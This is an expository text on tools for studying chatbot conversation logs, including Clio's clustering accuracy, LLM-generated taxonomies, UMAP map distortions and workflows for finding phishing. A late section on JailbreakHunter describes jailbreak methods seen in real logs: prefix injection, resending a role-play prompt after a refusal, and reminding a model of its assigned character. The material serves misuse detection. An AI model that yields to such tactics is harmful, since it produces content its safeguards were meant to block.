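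Names tend to get vaguer towards the top of the hierarchy. In a run on WildChat, one user's question about things that are "epistemologically real" and another's about a graphics chip's workload ended up in the same top category, "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". The prompts for steps 3 and 4 include a slight preference for names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which should help. But a small phishing cluster could still be two levels below a category named for business writing, and an analyst who opened only the top categories with alarming names would miss it.

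### How accurate Clio's clusters are

In December 2024, Tamkin and colleagues reported two kinds of test. In the first, people checked the output of each step by hand. They compared 200 conversations with their summaries. Half were chosen at random, and half ended with a turn that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. The summaries were accurate for 96% of the conversations. Claude's concern scores, from 1 to 5, also put the conversations in a similar order to the human reviewers' scores, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean identical order).

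The reviewers then checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle. For instance, a request to analyse a stock might end up in a cluster about business case studies. Finally, the reviewers checked 1,094 assignments of clusters to broader categories.

| What reviewers judged | Accurate, random conversations | Accurate, flagged conversations |
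|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations | 93% | 98% |
| Titles of clusters | 99% | 96% |
| Titles of broader categories | 95% | 99% |

The differences between the columns are small, and with 100 conversations in each half, the gap between 93% and 98% could easily be chance. The most common fault in the titles of flagged clusters is more informative. These titles were often too general about the type of harm. For example, "Write deceptive messages" would be accurate for a phishing cluster, but a title that mentions passwords would be more useful.

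The second test ran the whole process on invented conversations with known topics, because checking each step separately can't show how errors accumulate. The researchers listed 20 ordinary topics, such as financial planning. Claude divided each topic into subtopics, wrote prompts on them in 15 languages, and continued the conversations, which produced 19,476 conversations. The same procedure produced 19,488 conversations on 18 concerning topics, such as making illegal drugs.

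Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing the topics. The researchers then supplied the correct list of topics, and Claude assigned each cluster to one of them. In the ordinary set, 94% of conversations were placed under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. In the concerning set, accuracy was 84%.

Tamkin and colleagues explain the lower figure in several ways. Claude tends to be evasive about harmful subjects, which probably hurt both the invented conversations and Clio's handling of them. Some of the concerning topics also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. The test doesn't separate these causes, so 84% may understate how well Clio sorts real conversations about harmful subjects.

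Supplying the correct topics made the task easier than in normal use, where Clio has to generate its own categories. When it did so on the same data, most results were sensible, but it put many of the conversations about geopolitics into "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

### Why topic accuracy is not recall for harm

The 84% figure measures how well Clio tells one kind of harm from another in a set where every conversation was about a concerning topic and the topics averaged more than 1,000 examples each. It is not the share of harmful conversations that Clio finds, because the test did not include the investigator's task of finding 2,000 phishing requests among 998,000 other conversations.

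A conversation can also count as correctly grouped when the cluster's name hides its harm. If Clio files a phishing request under "Write emails for banks", the topic is right, but an investigator has no reason to open the cluster. Conversely, in the run with Clio's own categories, some of the invented requests for help with academic cheating went into "conduct unethical scientific research or falsify results", which is the wrong topic but a cluster that anyone looking for misconduct would open.

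Overall accuracy also barely reflects rare problems. If Clio misfiled all 2,000 phishing requests and nothing else, it would still be 99.8% accurate on the full log. At the 3% error rate from the hand review, about 30,000 conversations in a million would be in the wrong cluster, 15 times the number of phishing requests. Measuring recall requires conversations already known to be harmful, mixed with ordinary traffic at a realistic rate.

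### Letting a model propose the categories

All the methods so far group conversations first and name the groups afterwards. A language model can instead read a sample of conversations, write a list of categories, and then sort conversations into them. Wan and colleagues developed one such method, TnT-LLM, at Microsoft. A model summarises each conversation in about 20 words for a particular purpose, such as identifying what the user wants. It drafts categories from a first batch of 200 summaries, then revises the list as it reads further batches. In a final step, the model checks the list.

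They compared this with k-means on Bing Copilot conversations, using GPT-4 to name the k-means clusters. Both approaches had to produce 10 categories of user intent and 25 subject areas. Three of the researchers, who didn't know which method had produced which label, judged 200 English conversations. For each conversation, they chose the better fit between the assigned label and another label picked at random from the same list. TnT-LLM with GPT-4 did best in most comparisons. K-means did reasonably well on subject areas but poorly on intent.

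That difference matters for finding misuse, since a phishing email and a genuine bank notice have the same subject but differ in intent. The comparison can't show whether TnT-LLM would separate them, because Wan and colleagues removed harmful conversations before the experiment. Beating a random label is also easy when that label might be about an unrelated subject.

Categories drawn from a sample can also miss rare problems. The researchers used about 5,750 conversations to develop the list. If 0.2% of those had been phishing requests, there would have been 11 or 12 spread over 29 batches, and a model limited to ten categories would have been very unlikely to give them their own. TnT-LLM lets the model answer "Other", but a broad category such as "Content creation" can include almost anything, and fewer than 0.5% of the test conversations were labelled "Other".

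*From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) used a variant that may help with this. It runs k-means on the summaries, then fills each batch by taking summaries from each cluster in turn, so small clusters are as well represented in the early batches as large ones. This can help with a rare problem only if k-means puts its summaries in a separate cluster.

Once the categories exist, labelling a whole log need not be expensive. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 label a sample of the Copilot conversations, then trained small classifiers on those labels. For user intent, the best classifier agreed with human labels on 65.8% of 400 English conversations, compared with 65.5% for GPT-4. The classifiers did worse in other languages, and how much worse depended heavily on the embedding model. A simple classifier matched GPT-4's labels on 76% of English and 73% of non-English conversations with one embedding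 model, and on 75% and 62% with another.

LLooM, Lam and colleagues' method, writes each category as a question. For the toxic comments, it proposed the category "Dismissal of women's concerns", with the question of whether a comment dismissed or invalidated women's fears, concerns or experiences. A model first extracts the important details from each text, an algorithm clusters these extracts, and a model proposes categories for each cluster. A model then scores every text against every category from 0 to 1.

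LLooM's concepts covered 93% of the examples across four collections, compared with 77.7% for cluster-based topic models, and LLooM produced twice as many high-quality topics as BERTopic. Coverage measures only whether a text fitted some concept, so it is weak evidence that LLooM found the important ones. For an investigator, the bigger advantage is that she can add her own concept, such as "Does the user want a message that pretends to come from someone else?" A conversation can also score highly on several concepts, whereas k-means assigns it to only one cluster. The drawback is the computation required, because a model has to apply each new question to every conversation.

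### How the approaches compare

*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) tested both kinds of method on seven sets of texts that people had already sorted into categories. In the paper's own method, one model directs several others. Some propose categories from different samples, one merges the proposals, and others test the list on unseen texts and examine where it works poorly. A cheaper model then assigns every text to a category or to none.

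They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which checks whether the method and the human labels agree on keeping each pair of texts together or apart. A perfect match scores 1 and random grouping scores about 0. Four of the seven sets show the pattern. The figures in brackets are the number of categories each method produced when the number wasn't set in advance.

| Method | Banking questions (77 categories) | Assistant requests (150) | Newsgroup posts (20) | Forum titles (121) |
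|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means on a language model's embeddings, true number given | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Agentic method, true number given | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Agentic method, number not given | 0.66 (72) | 0.33 (177) | 0.53 (18) | 0.18 (35) |
| BERTopic | 0.60 (90) | 0.26 (166) | 0.17 (272) | 0.17 (70) |
| TopicGPT | 0.01 (5) | 0.05 (14) | 0.28 (18) | 0.13 (30) |
| Huang and He's method | 0.57 (131) | 0.13 (766) | 0.22 (377) | 0.02 (2,764) |

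TopicGPT and Huang and He's method both ask a model for categories through a fixed series of prompts, and both often did worse than k-means. The prompts don't specify how broad a category should be, so TopicGPT sorted 77 kinds of banking question into five groups, while Huang and He's method split 121 forums into 2,764. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both methods, because they normally receive some of the correct labels as examples, which Löwe and Silcock withheld. But someone exploring a new log doesn't have the correct labels or know the true number of categories.

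The assistant requests are the most relevant to rare conversations, because 18% of them belong to no category. K-means has to assign these requests to a group, whereas the agentic method can leave them ungrouped, which probably explains much of the gap between their scores of 0.28 and 0.73. On another measure, which penalises errors on uncategorised requests less, the scores were closer, at 0.87 and 0.93.

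K-means was much cheaper. Its embeddings cost $0.39 for all seven sets, about 82,000 texts, while the agentic method would have cost about $246 at standard prices when given the number of categories. All the texts were in English, and most were a single short sentence, so the ranking could differ for conversations with ten exchanges.

Combining the approaches may work better than using either alone. In a test on scientific papers, *SC-Taxo* (2026) measured purity, the share of papers that belong to their group's most common true category. TnT-LLM scored 57.6%, and the better of two methods built on conventional clustering scored 50.6%. Two methods that use a language model to guide the clustering scored 62.2% and 64.8%. Clio is also a kind of hybrid, since Claude determines what the embeddings describe and k-means groups them.

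### Grouping by chosen features

An ordinary embedding mixes subject, tone and style in numbers that nobody can interpret individually. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a list of features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as mentions of dogs. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Jiang and colleagues ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of 65,536 features became active anywhere in it.

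They compared texts by Jaccard similarity, the number of features two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose one request has the features "urgent tone", "asks for a password" and "banking", and another has "urgent tone", "asks for a password" and "parcel delivery". They share two of four features, so their similarity is 0.5. If the analyst keeps only the features related to pressure and passwords, the similarity rises to 1, and fake bank notices and fake delivery notices can form one cluster.

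In the clearest demonstration, Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by content, such as money or time, and so did embeddings from a model told to focus on reasoning style. When the researchers kept only the features related to step-by-step reasoning, the clusters separated solutions that used words like "first" and "then" from those that used "so" and "since".

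The feature-based clusters were less clearly separated. In a test, a model read only the cluster descriptions and tried to put each solution back in its original cluster. It succeeded for 55% to 75% of the solutions in the feature-based clusters and 42% to 98% in the ordinary clusters, with two of the three ordinary clusters above 90%. Jiang and colleagues also note that sparse autoencoders take more computation than ordinary embeddings and that nobody has optimised them for measuring similarity.

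Jiang and colleagues' search experiments suggest that features could help find faulty responses. When they searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", the search using an ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the search using features returned a response that repeated itself. Harmful content may be harder to find this way. They used features published by the company Goodfire, and only 61,521 of the 65,536 came with descriptions. They suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many of the harmful ones, which a misuse investigator would most want to select.

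## Drawing the map and reading its distances

Reducing embeddings from hundreds of numbers to two changes some of the distances between them. Three conversations that are equally unlike one another can sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but a fourth that is just as unlike the others can't be placed on the page at that same distance from all three. Anyone reading a map needs to know which distances the projection is designed to preserve.

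Clio and WildVis both draw their maps with UMAP, which links each conversation to its nearest neighbours and then searches for a layout that keeps linked conversations together (McInnes, Healy and Melville, *UMAP*, 2018).

### How UMAP links conversations

For each conversation, UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours in the original embeddings. Clio sets k to 15 and measures distance as 1 minus cosine similarity. The link from conversation i to its neighbour j gets the weight

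w(i, j) = exp(−(d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between conversations i and j, and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. The software chooses σᵢ separately for each conversation so that its k weights add up to log₂ k, which is about 3.9 for 15 neighbours.

Suppose k is 4, so the weights must add up to 2. In one conversation, a user asks for a bank newsletter, and the log has many close matches. In another, a user asks how to open a neighbour's lock, and nothing else in the log is much like it.

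| | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter request: distance | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Lock request: distance | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weight in both cases | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weights are identical, so they no longer show that the lock request is far from everything else. McInnes and colleagues intended this rescaling. Their theory assumes that the data lie evenly across some underlying surface, and UMAP stretches or shrinks the distances around each point to make that true.

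The weight from one conversation to another can differ from the weight in the opposite direction, and UMAP combines the two as w(i, j) + w(j, i) − w(i, j) × w(j, i). For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.25 combine to 0.625. The lock request's nearest neighbour might be a recipe request that has plenty of closer neighbours, so that the weight from the lock request to the recipe request is 1 and the weight back is 0. The combined weight is still 1 + 0 − 1 × 0 = 1, the maximum, so the layout will pull the lock request towards the recipes.

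### How UMAP arranges the points

On the map, the strength of the connection between two points depends on the distance D between them:

v = 1 / (1 + a × D²ᵇ)

The constants a and b depend on a setting described below. UMAP looks for positions that make each v match the corresponding w, by reducing this sum over all pairs:

C = Σ [w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))]

The first term is large when strongly linked conversations are far apart, and the second is large when unlinked ones are close together.

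The second term also explains why wide gaps mean little. With a and b both set to 1, an unlinked pair adds about 0.105 to the sum when the points are 3 units apart, 0.010 at 10 units and 0.001 at 30 units. Once two unlinked groups are well separated, the sum is nearly the same whether they are fairly close or at opposite ends of the map.

Checking every pair would be slow, so the software uses sampling. It starts from a rough layout computed from the links, then goes through the links many times, pulling linked points together and pushing them away from a few points chosen at random, in steps that shrink to zero. Because of the random choices, two runs on the same data give different maps. But the method is fast. In 2018, McInnes and colleagues mapped three million word embeddings in about 200 minutes, while the older method t-SNE needed several days.

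### What the two main settings do

The number of neighbours determines how small a group can be and still appear separate on the map. Thirty near-identical phishing requests can fill one another's lists of 15 neighbours and form a separate cluster. If there are only three, each has two neighbours in the group and 13 outside it. The two in the group can contribute at most 2 to the total weight of 3.9, so the other 13 share at least 1.9, which keeps the group connected to the points around it. Increasing the number of neighbours shows the broad shape of the data but blurs small groups, while reducing it keeps fine detail but can break the map into many pieces and make random variation look like structure.

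The minimum distance controls how tightly points can pack together. UMAP chooses a and b so that v stays close to 1 up to this distance and then decreases. Clio sets it to 0, so similar conversations can land almost on top of one another. A larger value spreads them out, making individual points easier to see and click. McInnes and colleagues regard this setting as essentially aesthetic.

### Adding conversations to an existing map

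WildVis has to place conversations on its map after drawing it, because a search adds matches from the full dataset and these need positions immediately.

Deng and colleagues ruled out t-SNE for this reason. Introduced in 2008, t-SNE turns the distances from each conversation into shares that add up to 1:

p(j | i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²)

It then moves the points until shares computed in a similar way from the map match these as closely as possible. This gives a position to each conversation it started with, but no rule for placing a new one.

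Parametric UMAP learns a rule for placing new conversations on the map. Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner (2020), in *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning*, kept UMAP's links but trained a neural network to turn an embedding into a position, adjusting the network instead of moving the points directly. Placing a new conversation then takes only one pass through the network. The resulting maps were about as good as those of ordinary UMAP. In WildVis, a search on the map page took 0.43 seconds on average, and the tool stores each new position for reuse.

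An old map may be a poor guide to new kinds of conversation, though. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, used a UMAP map of cells to place random data that had no groups, and the random points took on a structure like that of the cells. They did not test parametric UMAP, but a network trained on last year's traffic also has to place a new type of scam somewhere, and that may well be among familiar requests. An investigator looking for new problems should therefore redraw the map from time to time.

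### How far to trust nearness

The most detailed evidence on distortion comes from biology, where researchers map cells by the activity of thousands of genes. Chari and Pachter listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data and its 30 nearest on the map. The Jaccard distance between the two lists, which rises as they share fewer cells, averaged above 0.7. At 0.7, the lists would share about 14 of their 30 cells.

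Chari and Pachter also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of how well a map preserves distances between and within cell types, the elephant did about as well as UMAP and t-SNE. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive even for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (2024) that these measures were the wrong test, since UMAP and t-SNE don't try to preserve distances. They reproduced the elephant result, then measured how many of a cell's ten nearest neighbours each map kept. UMAP and t-SNE kept between 15% and 40%, compared with under 5% for both the elephant and principal component analysis (PCA), which draws the data along the two directions in which they vary most. More importantly, neighbours on the UMAP and t-SNE maps belonged to the same cell type more than 90% of the time,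 compared with less than 62% for the elephant and PCA. The cell types in these data had come from clustering, which might have favoured some methods, but simulated data with known types led to the same conclusion.

Lause and colleagues have the better argument when the map is used to choose what to read. The points around a known phishing request are probably about the same subject, and reading one that isn't takes only a minute or two. But a genuine bank notice and a fake one could easily count as the same type, and most of a conversation's nearest neighbours in the original embeddings will be elsewhere on the map. An investigator who wants variants of a particular request should list its nearest neighbours in those embeddings instead of clicking on the surrounding points.

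### Why a wide gap means little

Chari and Pachter also ranked cell types by their distance from one another. The rankings on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the original data, and some were reversed.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that even a perfectly clustered t-SNE map can come from data with almost no clusters. The core of the argument is that adding the same amount A to every squared distance doesn't change the map. Each exponential in the formula for p(j | i) is multiplied by exp(−A/2σᵢ²), and this factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

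Suppose a log contains two groups of conversations, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 between any two conversations in the same group and 0.80 between any two in different groups. If all embeddings have length 1, the squared distances are 0.1 and 0.4. Now suppose a second log has the same groups, but every squared distance is larger by 1.5. Its squared distances are 1.6 and 1.9, which correspond to similarities of 0.20 and 0.05. t-SNE can draw exactly the same map for both logs, even though the first consists of two sets of near-duplicates and hardly any two conversations in the second are alike.

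UMAP is not exactly invariant to this change, but it has a similar weakness. Bergam and colleagues took a real set of 2,638 cells and made an altered copy with much weaker groups. UMAP produced clearly separate clusters for both, though in different positions. This matters particularly for chat logs if, as Tamkin and colleagues believe, conversations form a continuum. A map could show a clean break between payment reminders and fake account warnings where the log has a gradual transition.

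Colour can make a gap between clusters even more persuasive. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), a project to sequence the genomes of a million Americans drew criticism for a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race, in which UMAP itself had produced the sharp clusters. A map coloured by safety flags can mislead readers in the same way, because flagged conversations may look like a separate group even when their embeddings overlap heavily with those of unflagged ones.

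Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, found that such misreadings are common even among specialists. They reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. From earlier evaluations, they judged both methods suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for comparing distances between points or clusters, comparing density, or seeing how well coloured classes separate. Researchers often used them for the unsuitable tasks anyway, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The pattern was similar in papers published after a 2016 guide by Wattenberg and colleagues warned about distances between clusters in t-SNE. The methods' popularity may partly explain this. Three of the 12 practitioners whom Jeon and colleagues interviewed used UMAP because they thought reviewers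 might criticise an alternative.

### Lone conversations and crowded areas

The evidence on outliers conflicts. Jeon and colleagues rate UMAP and t-SNE as suitable for finding them, citing a user study in which people did better with these methods than with PCA. Bergam and colleagues call t-SNE unsuitable. They mapped 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. All 50 were outliers in the original data, and PCA kept most of them apart, but t-SNE mixed them with the other records.

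They found much the same with text. When they added about 1,100 artificial outliers to the embeddings of 2,225 BBC News articles, the five topic clusters on the t-SNE map looked as clean as before, because the outliers had blended in.

The two findings may concern different kinds of outlier. A map can show that a point doesn't fit the cluster beside it, but it can't show how far that point is from everything else. The lock request is an outlier because it is far from everything else, and its link weights show why UMAP would have trouble with it too. An investigator can find such requests by calculating each conversation's distance to its nearest neighbour in the original embeddings and reading those with the largest distances. Many will just be odd, but the lock request will be near the top of the list.

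Density is also hard to judge by eye. UMAP rescales the distances around every conversation, so a tight group of scripted prompts and a loose group of requests for life advice can look equally compact. A variant called densMAP tries to preserve these differences in density. The number of points in an island is still informative if the map shows every conversation or a random sample. But many points overlap when the minimum distance is set to 0, so it is safer to count them with software. Directions on a UMAP map have no meaning because its axes don't correspond to any property of the conversations.

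### Checking a map before acting on it

Suppose the investigator maps 20,000 conversations with Clio's settings. One island contains 60 requests for urgent account notices, 12 of them flagged, and it touches a large area of bank newsletters. Another island, on the opposite side of the map, contains 50 requests for parcel-delivery notices, none of them flagged. On this map, the account notices look like an offshoot of ordinary bank work, seemingly unrelated to the parcel notices.

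For each account notice, she first lists the ten nearest conversations in the original embeddings and the ten nearest on the map. On average, four conversations appear on both lists. In a random arrangement of 20,000 points, almost none would. Nearly all the original neighbours are in the same island as the notice, so the island is a real group, but the arrangement of points inside it is unreliable.

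Next she redraws the map five times with different random seeds. The account island appears every time, but the parcel island is beside it in two of the maps and far away in three. When she raises the number of neighbours from 15 to 100, the two islands are together in every run. With 15 neighbours, nearly all of the account notices' neighbours were in their own island. A few payment reminders linked it to the newsletters, but nothing linked it to the parcels. With 100 neighbours, each account notice's list has to extend beyond its group of 60.

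Finally, she returns to the original embeddings. Account notices have an average cosine similarity of 0.74 with parcel notices and 0.52 with newsletters, so the parcel notices are the closer match, even though they were on the far side of the first map. She reads ten of them and finds that most contain a request for a link that collects card details, which the classifier had missed.

An island of points that disappears when the map is rerun with a new seed is suspect, but one that survives could still be an artefact. McInnes and colleagues tested stability by shifting, rotating and rescaling one map to fit another as closely as possible, then measuring the remaining differences. UMAP maps of 5% of a million cells matched the full UMAP map better than t-SNE's partial maps matched its full map at any sample size. But *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* reports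 that some maps are extremely stable even though they are fitting noise.

One way to test for this is to shuffle each column of the embeddings separately, so that every conversation gets a random mixture of other conversations' numbers, and redraw the map. If the shuffled data also form islands, islands alone are weak evidence of real groups. UMAP is more likely to find patterns in noise when it has few points, and McInnes and colleagues advise particular caution below 500. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a formal test for unreliable maps of cells. The test also helps to choose the settings.

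### Maps, trees, tables and contours

A projection error matters less if nothing else depends on the map. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio's projection only in the internal interface, and it affected none of their published results. Clio forms its clusters from the full 768-dimensional embeddings. BERTopic reduces the embeddings with UMAP before clustering, so distortions can change which conversations are grouped together.

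Clio's interface shows the same clusters as a map and as a tree. An analyst can colour the map by cluster size, growth or safety scores. Selecting a cluster opens a breakdown by language, length and other facets, including changes over time. The analyst can also sort the clusters by a facet into a ranked table.

| Display | Most useful for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Browsing related groups, noticing unexpected islands | Reading meaning into gaps and density |
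| Tree | Moving from broad subjects to specific ones | Missing a small group under a vague heading |
| Ranked table | Deciding what to read first | Small clusters with extreme percentages |
| Density contours with keywords | Getting an overview when points overlap | Contours that change with the settings |

A ranked table is probably the safest place to start, because its numbers don't depend on the projection. It should show counts as well as percentages. By percentage alone, a cluster with 3 flagged conversations out of 15 ranks above one with 300 out of 3,000. A map or tree can then help show which clusters are related, which the table doesn't.

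WizMap, an open-source viewer released in 2023, uses the contour approach. It draws lines around crowded areas, like the height lines on a hiking map, and prints distinctive keywords over each region. The keywords become more specific as the user zooms in. This is easier to read than thousands of overlapping points, but the contours show crowding on the map, which may differ from crowding in the original data.

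Contours can mislead, as Chari and Pachter showed when they compared cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus. Some populations seemed to exist in only one condition when UMAP used 5 neighbours but not when it used 50, or vice versa. An analyst comparing contours for June and July could mistake a similar artefact for a new kind of misuse. Counting the conversations in each cluster for each month would be a better test.

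### A map of structure instead of meaning

*Conversational DNA* (Lin, 2025) places conversations by how the exchange unfolds, whereas the maps above all place them by topic. The current version, revised in 2026, covers 151,489 episodes, each a stretch of 4 to 12 turns, from eight collections including WildChat. It describes each episode with 19 measurements, such as the number of turns, how often the speaker changes, how many turns ask for clarification, and how many words neighbouring turns share.

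Lin then uses PCA to draw the map. Each axis is a known combination of the 19 measurements, so it has a meaning, unlike UMAP's axes. Together the axes retain 44.4% of the variation, so two episodes that appear close may still differ considerably in ways the map doesn't show.

Such a map could help find failed responses. Two conversations in which users keep rephrasing a question, one about tax and the other about a recipe, would be far apart on a topic map but might have a similar structure. Structure would be less useful for finding harmful requests, since a phishing email and a newsletter can follow the same pattern of request, draft and revision. Lin also removed the WildChat conversations flagged as toxic, so the present map leaves out much of what a misuse investigator would want.

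Gaps on this map can come from missing labels. In some of the human discussions, annotators marked which turns were questions, answers or clarifications, but the WildChat turns have no such labels. The share of labelled turns is itself one of the 19 measurements and strongly influences the horizontal axis, so chatbot conversations could look simpler than human ones just because they are unlabelled. Lin's interface displays this share for any group the user selects, which makes the error easier to catch. Crowded areas can also mislead, because the episodes overlap and one long conversation can supply up to 64 of them. Lin has not yet run a user study, so it is unclear whether analysts would find problems faster with this map than by reading transcripts.

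## Finding harmful exchanges

An investigator sorts or colours the clusters by a harm score, picks a cluster, and reads some of its conversations. If they look harmful, she checks what else the accounts behind them have done and confirms her suspicion before anyone bans an account. The map can help with the early steps, but it is hard to tell from the published cases how much.

### From a coloured cluster to a decision

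Suppose a safety classifier has flagged 1% of the investigator's million conversations. She sorts the clusters by the share of conversations flagged, leaving out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. The cluster "Write urgent account notices for bank customers" is near the top, with 80 of its 400 conversations flagged.

She reads 20 flagged conversations and 20 unflagged ones, all chosen at random. Fifteen of the flagged conversations and five of the unflagged ones contain phishing emails. If those shares hold for the whole cluster, it contains 60 flagged phishing conversations (three quarters of 80) and 80 unflagged ones (a quarter of 320). The classifier has probably missed more phishing here than it caught, and she would not have learned this by reading only what it flagged. The estimate of 80 is rough, because five out of 20 is compatible with a true share of about 11% to 47%, or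 roughly 35 to 150 conversations.

Next she widens the search by reading the nearest neighbours of each phishing email in the original embeddings and checking the account records for what else the same users did. Her 20 phishing conversations came from 12 accounts. Nine of these accounts were opened in the same week and use the same template with different bank names. Their other conversations are scattered over a dozen clusters and include translations of the notices into German and help with sorting a spreadsheet of email addresses. The spreadsheet request would not stand out by its harm score, but alongside the notices, the spreadsheet looks like a mailing list.

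The other three accounts belong to a company that sends fake phishing emails to bank staff as training. Its prompts look much like the criminals', so she needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as billing details or a remark elsewhere in the conversation. If she banned every account in the cluster, she would also ban this company and the users behind about 260 conversations that contain no phishing. Because of this risk, Anthropic took no automatic action based on Clio's clusters alone, according to Tamkin and colleagues.

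Even when an account was clearly used to cause harm, its owner may not be the culprit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access keys for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator who traced the attacks to the key's owner would have identified that company instead of the criminals.

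### From a region to a single prompt in JailbreakHunter

JailbreakHunter lets an analyst narrow a search from a group of conversations to one conversation and then to one prompt. The analyst first writes a filter, for example by model, language or type of flagged content. The tool then draws the remaining conversations on a UMAP map alongside 666 published jailbreak prompts. It counts a conversation as a successful attack and colours it pink if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged any of the model's responses. It counts the other conversations as failed attacks and colours them blue.

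The tool also divides the map into tiles and colours each tile's border on a scale from green to red according to its attack success rate, which is the number of pink conversations in the tile divided by the total. A tile whose only conversation is pink has a rate of 100% and a fully red border. An empty tile gets a rate of zero, so its border is as green as that of a tile full of failed attacks. An analyst should therefore check the conversation counts. When she draws a rectangle around an area, the tool shows these counts, the 50 most frequent words in the area, and a list of its conversations with the number of flagged prompts and responses in each.

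When the analyst opens a conversation, she sees a row for each exchange, showing whether the classifier flagged the prompt, whether it flagged the response, and how similar the prompt is to the closest of the 666 published prompts. In a long conversation, this lets her jump to the exchange where the model's behaviour changed. For a single prompt, the tool lists the five most similar published prompts and highlights the words or passages they share with it. A long shared passage suggests that the user copied a known jailbreak, while scattered shared words suggest a rewrite or a different prompt on the same subject.

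In their first case study, Jin and colleagues followed an expert who had filtered LMSYS-Chat-1M down to the 399 flagged English conversations with GPT-4. The expert noticed two groups of pink points away from the published jailbreaks and zoomed in on a red-bordered tile whose keywords suggested adult fiction. The area held 28 conversations, 25 of which (89%) counted as successful attacks. Many of their prompts began similarly.

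The expert opened one prompt and found a method resembling prefix injection, in which the user gets the model to begin its answer with set wording that makes a refusal less likely. The most similar published prompt also set up a sexual role-play, but it used a different strategy and the two shared no long passage. The expert therefore treated the prompt as a separate type and planned to include it in future tests of language models.

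### How much the JailbreakHunter cases prove

The 25 successes are conversations in which a classifier flagged something the model wrote. Nobody checked all 25 to see whether the model had broken its rules. The label can be wrong, since a classifier may flag a harmless love scene and miss clear instructions for a crime that contain no offensive language. Later research has used similar labels. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) counted an attack as successful if both the user's and the model's text scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

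The expert had also removed every unflagged conversation before drawing the map, so a high rate is unsurprising. To judge whether the region's rate is unusual, readers would need the rate among the other 371 conversations, which Jin and colleagues don't give in their account of the case. If 300 of those also had a flagged response, their rate would be 81%, and the red tile would hardly stand out.

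The expert might not have needed a map for so few conversations. Reading all 399 at a minute each would take less than seven hours. Many of the 28 began alike, so sorting all 399 by their opening words would probably have put a good part of the 28 together.

The prompt was not new either. The expert searched for it online and found that Zheng and colleagues had already documented it in the paper that released the dataset. It was missing only from the 666 prompts that JailbreakHunter uses for comparison. The tool can show that a prompt differs from those, but someone still has to check whether it is known elsewhere. The result is encouraging in one respect, because the expert found a real jailbreak without knowing in advance what it looked like.

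The second case study makes better use of the data. Another expert wanted to know how users get past a refusal, and filtered WildChat for conversations in which the classifier had flagged the first prompt, had not flagged the first response, and had flagged a later response. The first response also had to be short and contain a word such as "sorry" or "cannot". This left 503 conversations. In one group, a user had sent the same role-play prompt again after the refusal, and it had worked the second time. In another conversation, the user reminded the model of its assigned character whenever it began to refuse.

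A classifier that reads one exchange at a time could flag the harmful response but not show that repetition had produced it. The map helped the expert choose a group to read, but only after the filter had selected for a refusal followed by harmful output. The filter relied partly on matching words, which *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends for finding refusals and error messages. The guide also suggests simple statistics, such as conversation length, for finding unusual records.

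Nine experts tried JailbreakHunter, including two who had helped define its requirements. All nine found jailbreak prompts, and eight agreed that the tool made this easy. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the map view an average of 6.3 for identifying suspicious conversations but only 4.9 for understanding what a group of conversations had in common. The tool's overall score on a usability questionnaire was 68.7 out of 100, close to the often-quoted average of 68.

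These ratings show that the experts liked the tool, especially for narrowing down what to read. They don't show whether it works better than other methods, because nobody did the same task with a keyword search or a sorted table. Jin and colleagues also didn't count how many jailbreaks the experts missed, and they say the tool needs a larger and more varied evaluation.

### Coordinated abuse that looks harmless

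The search-engine spam that Clio uncovered would probably not have stood out on a map coloured by harm, because each request seemed harmless by itself. To find abuse like this, an analyst needs to colour or sort clusters by size, growth or number of accounts as well as by harm.

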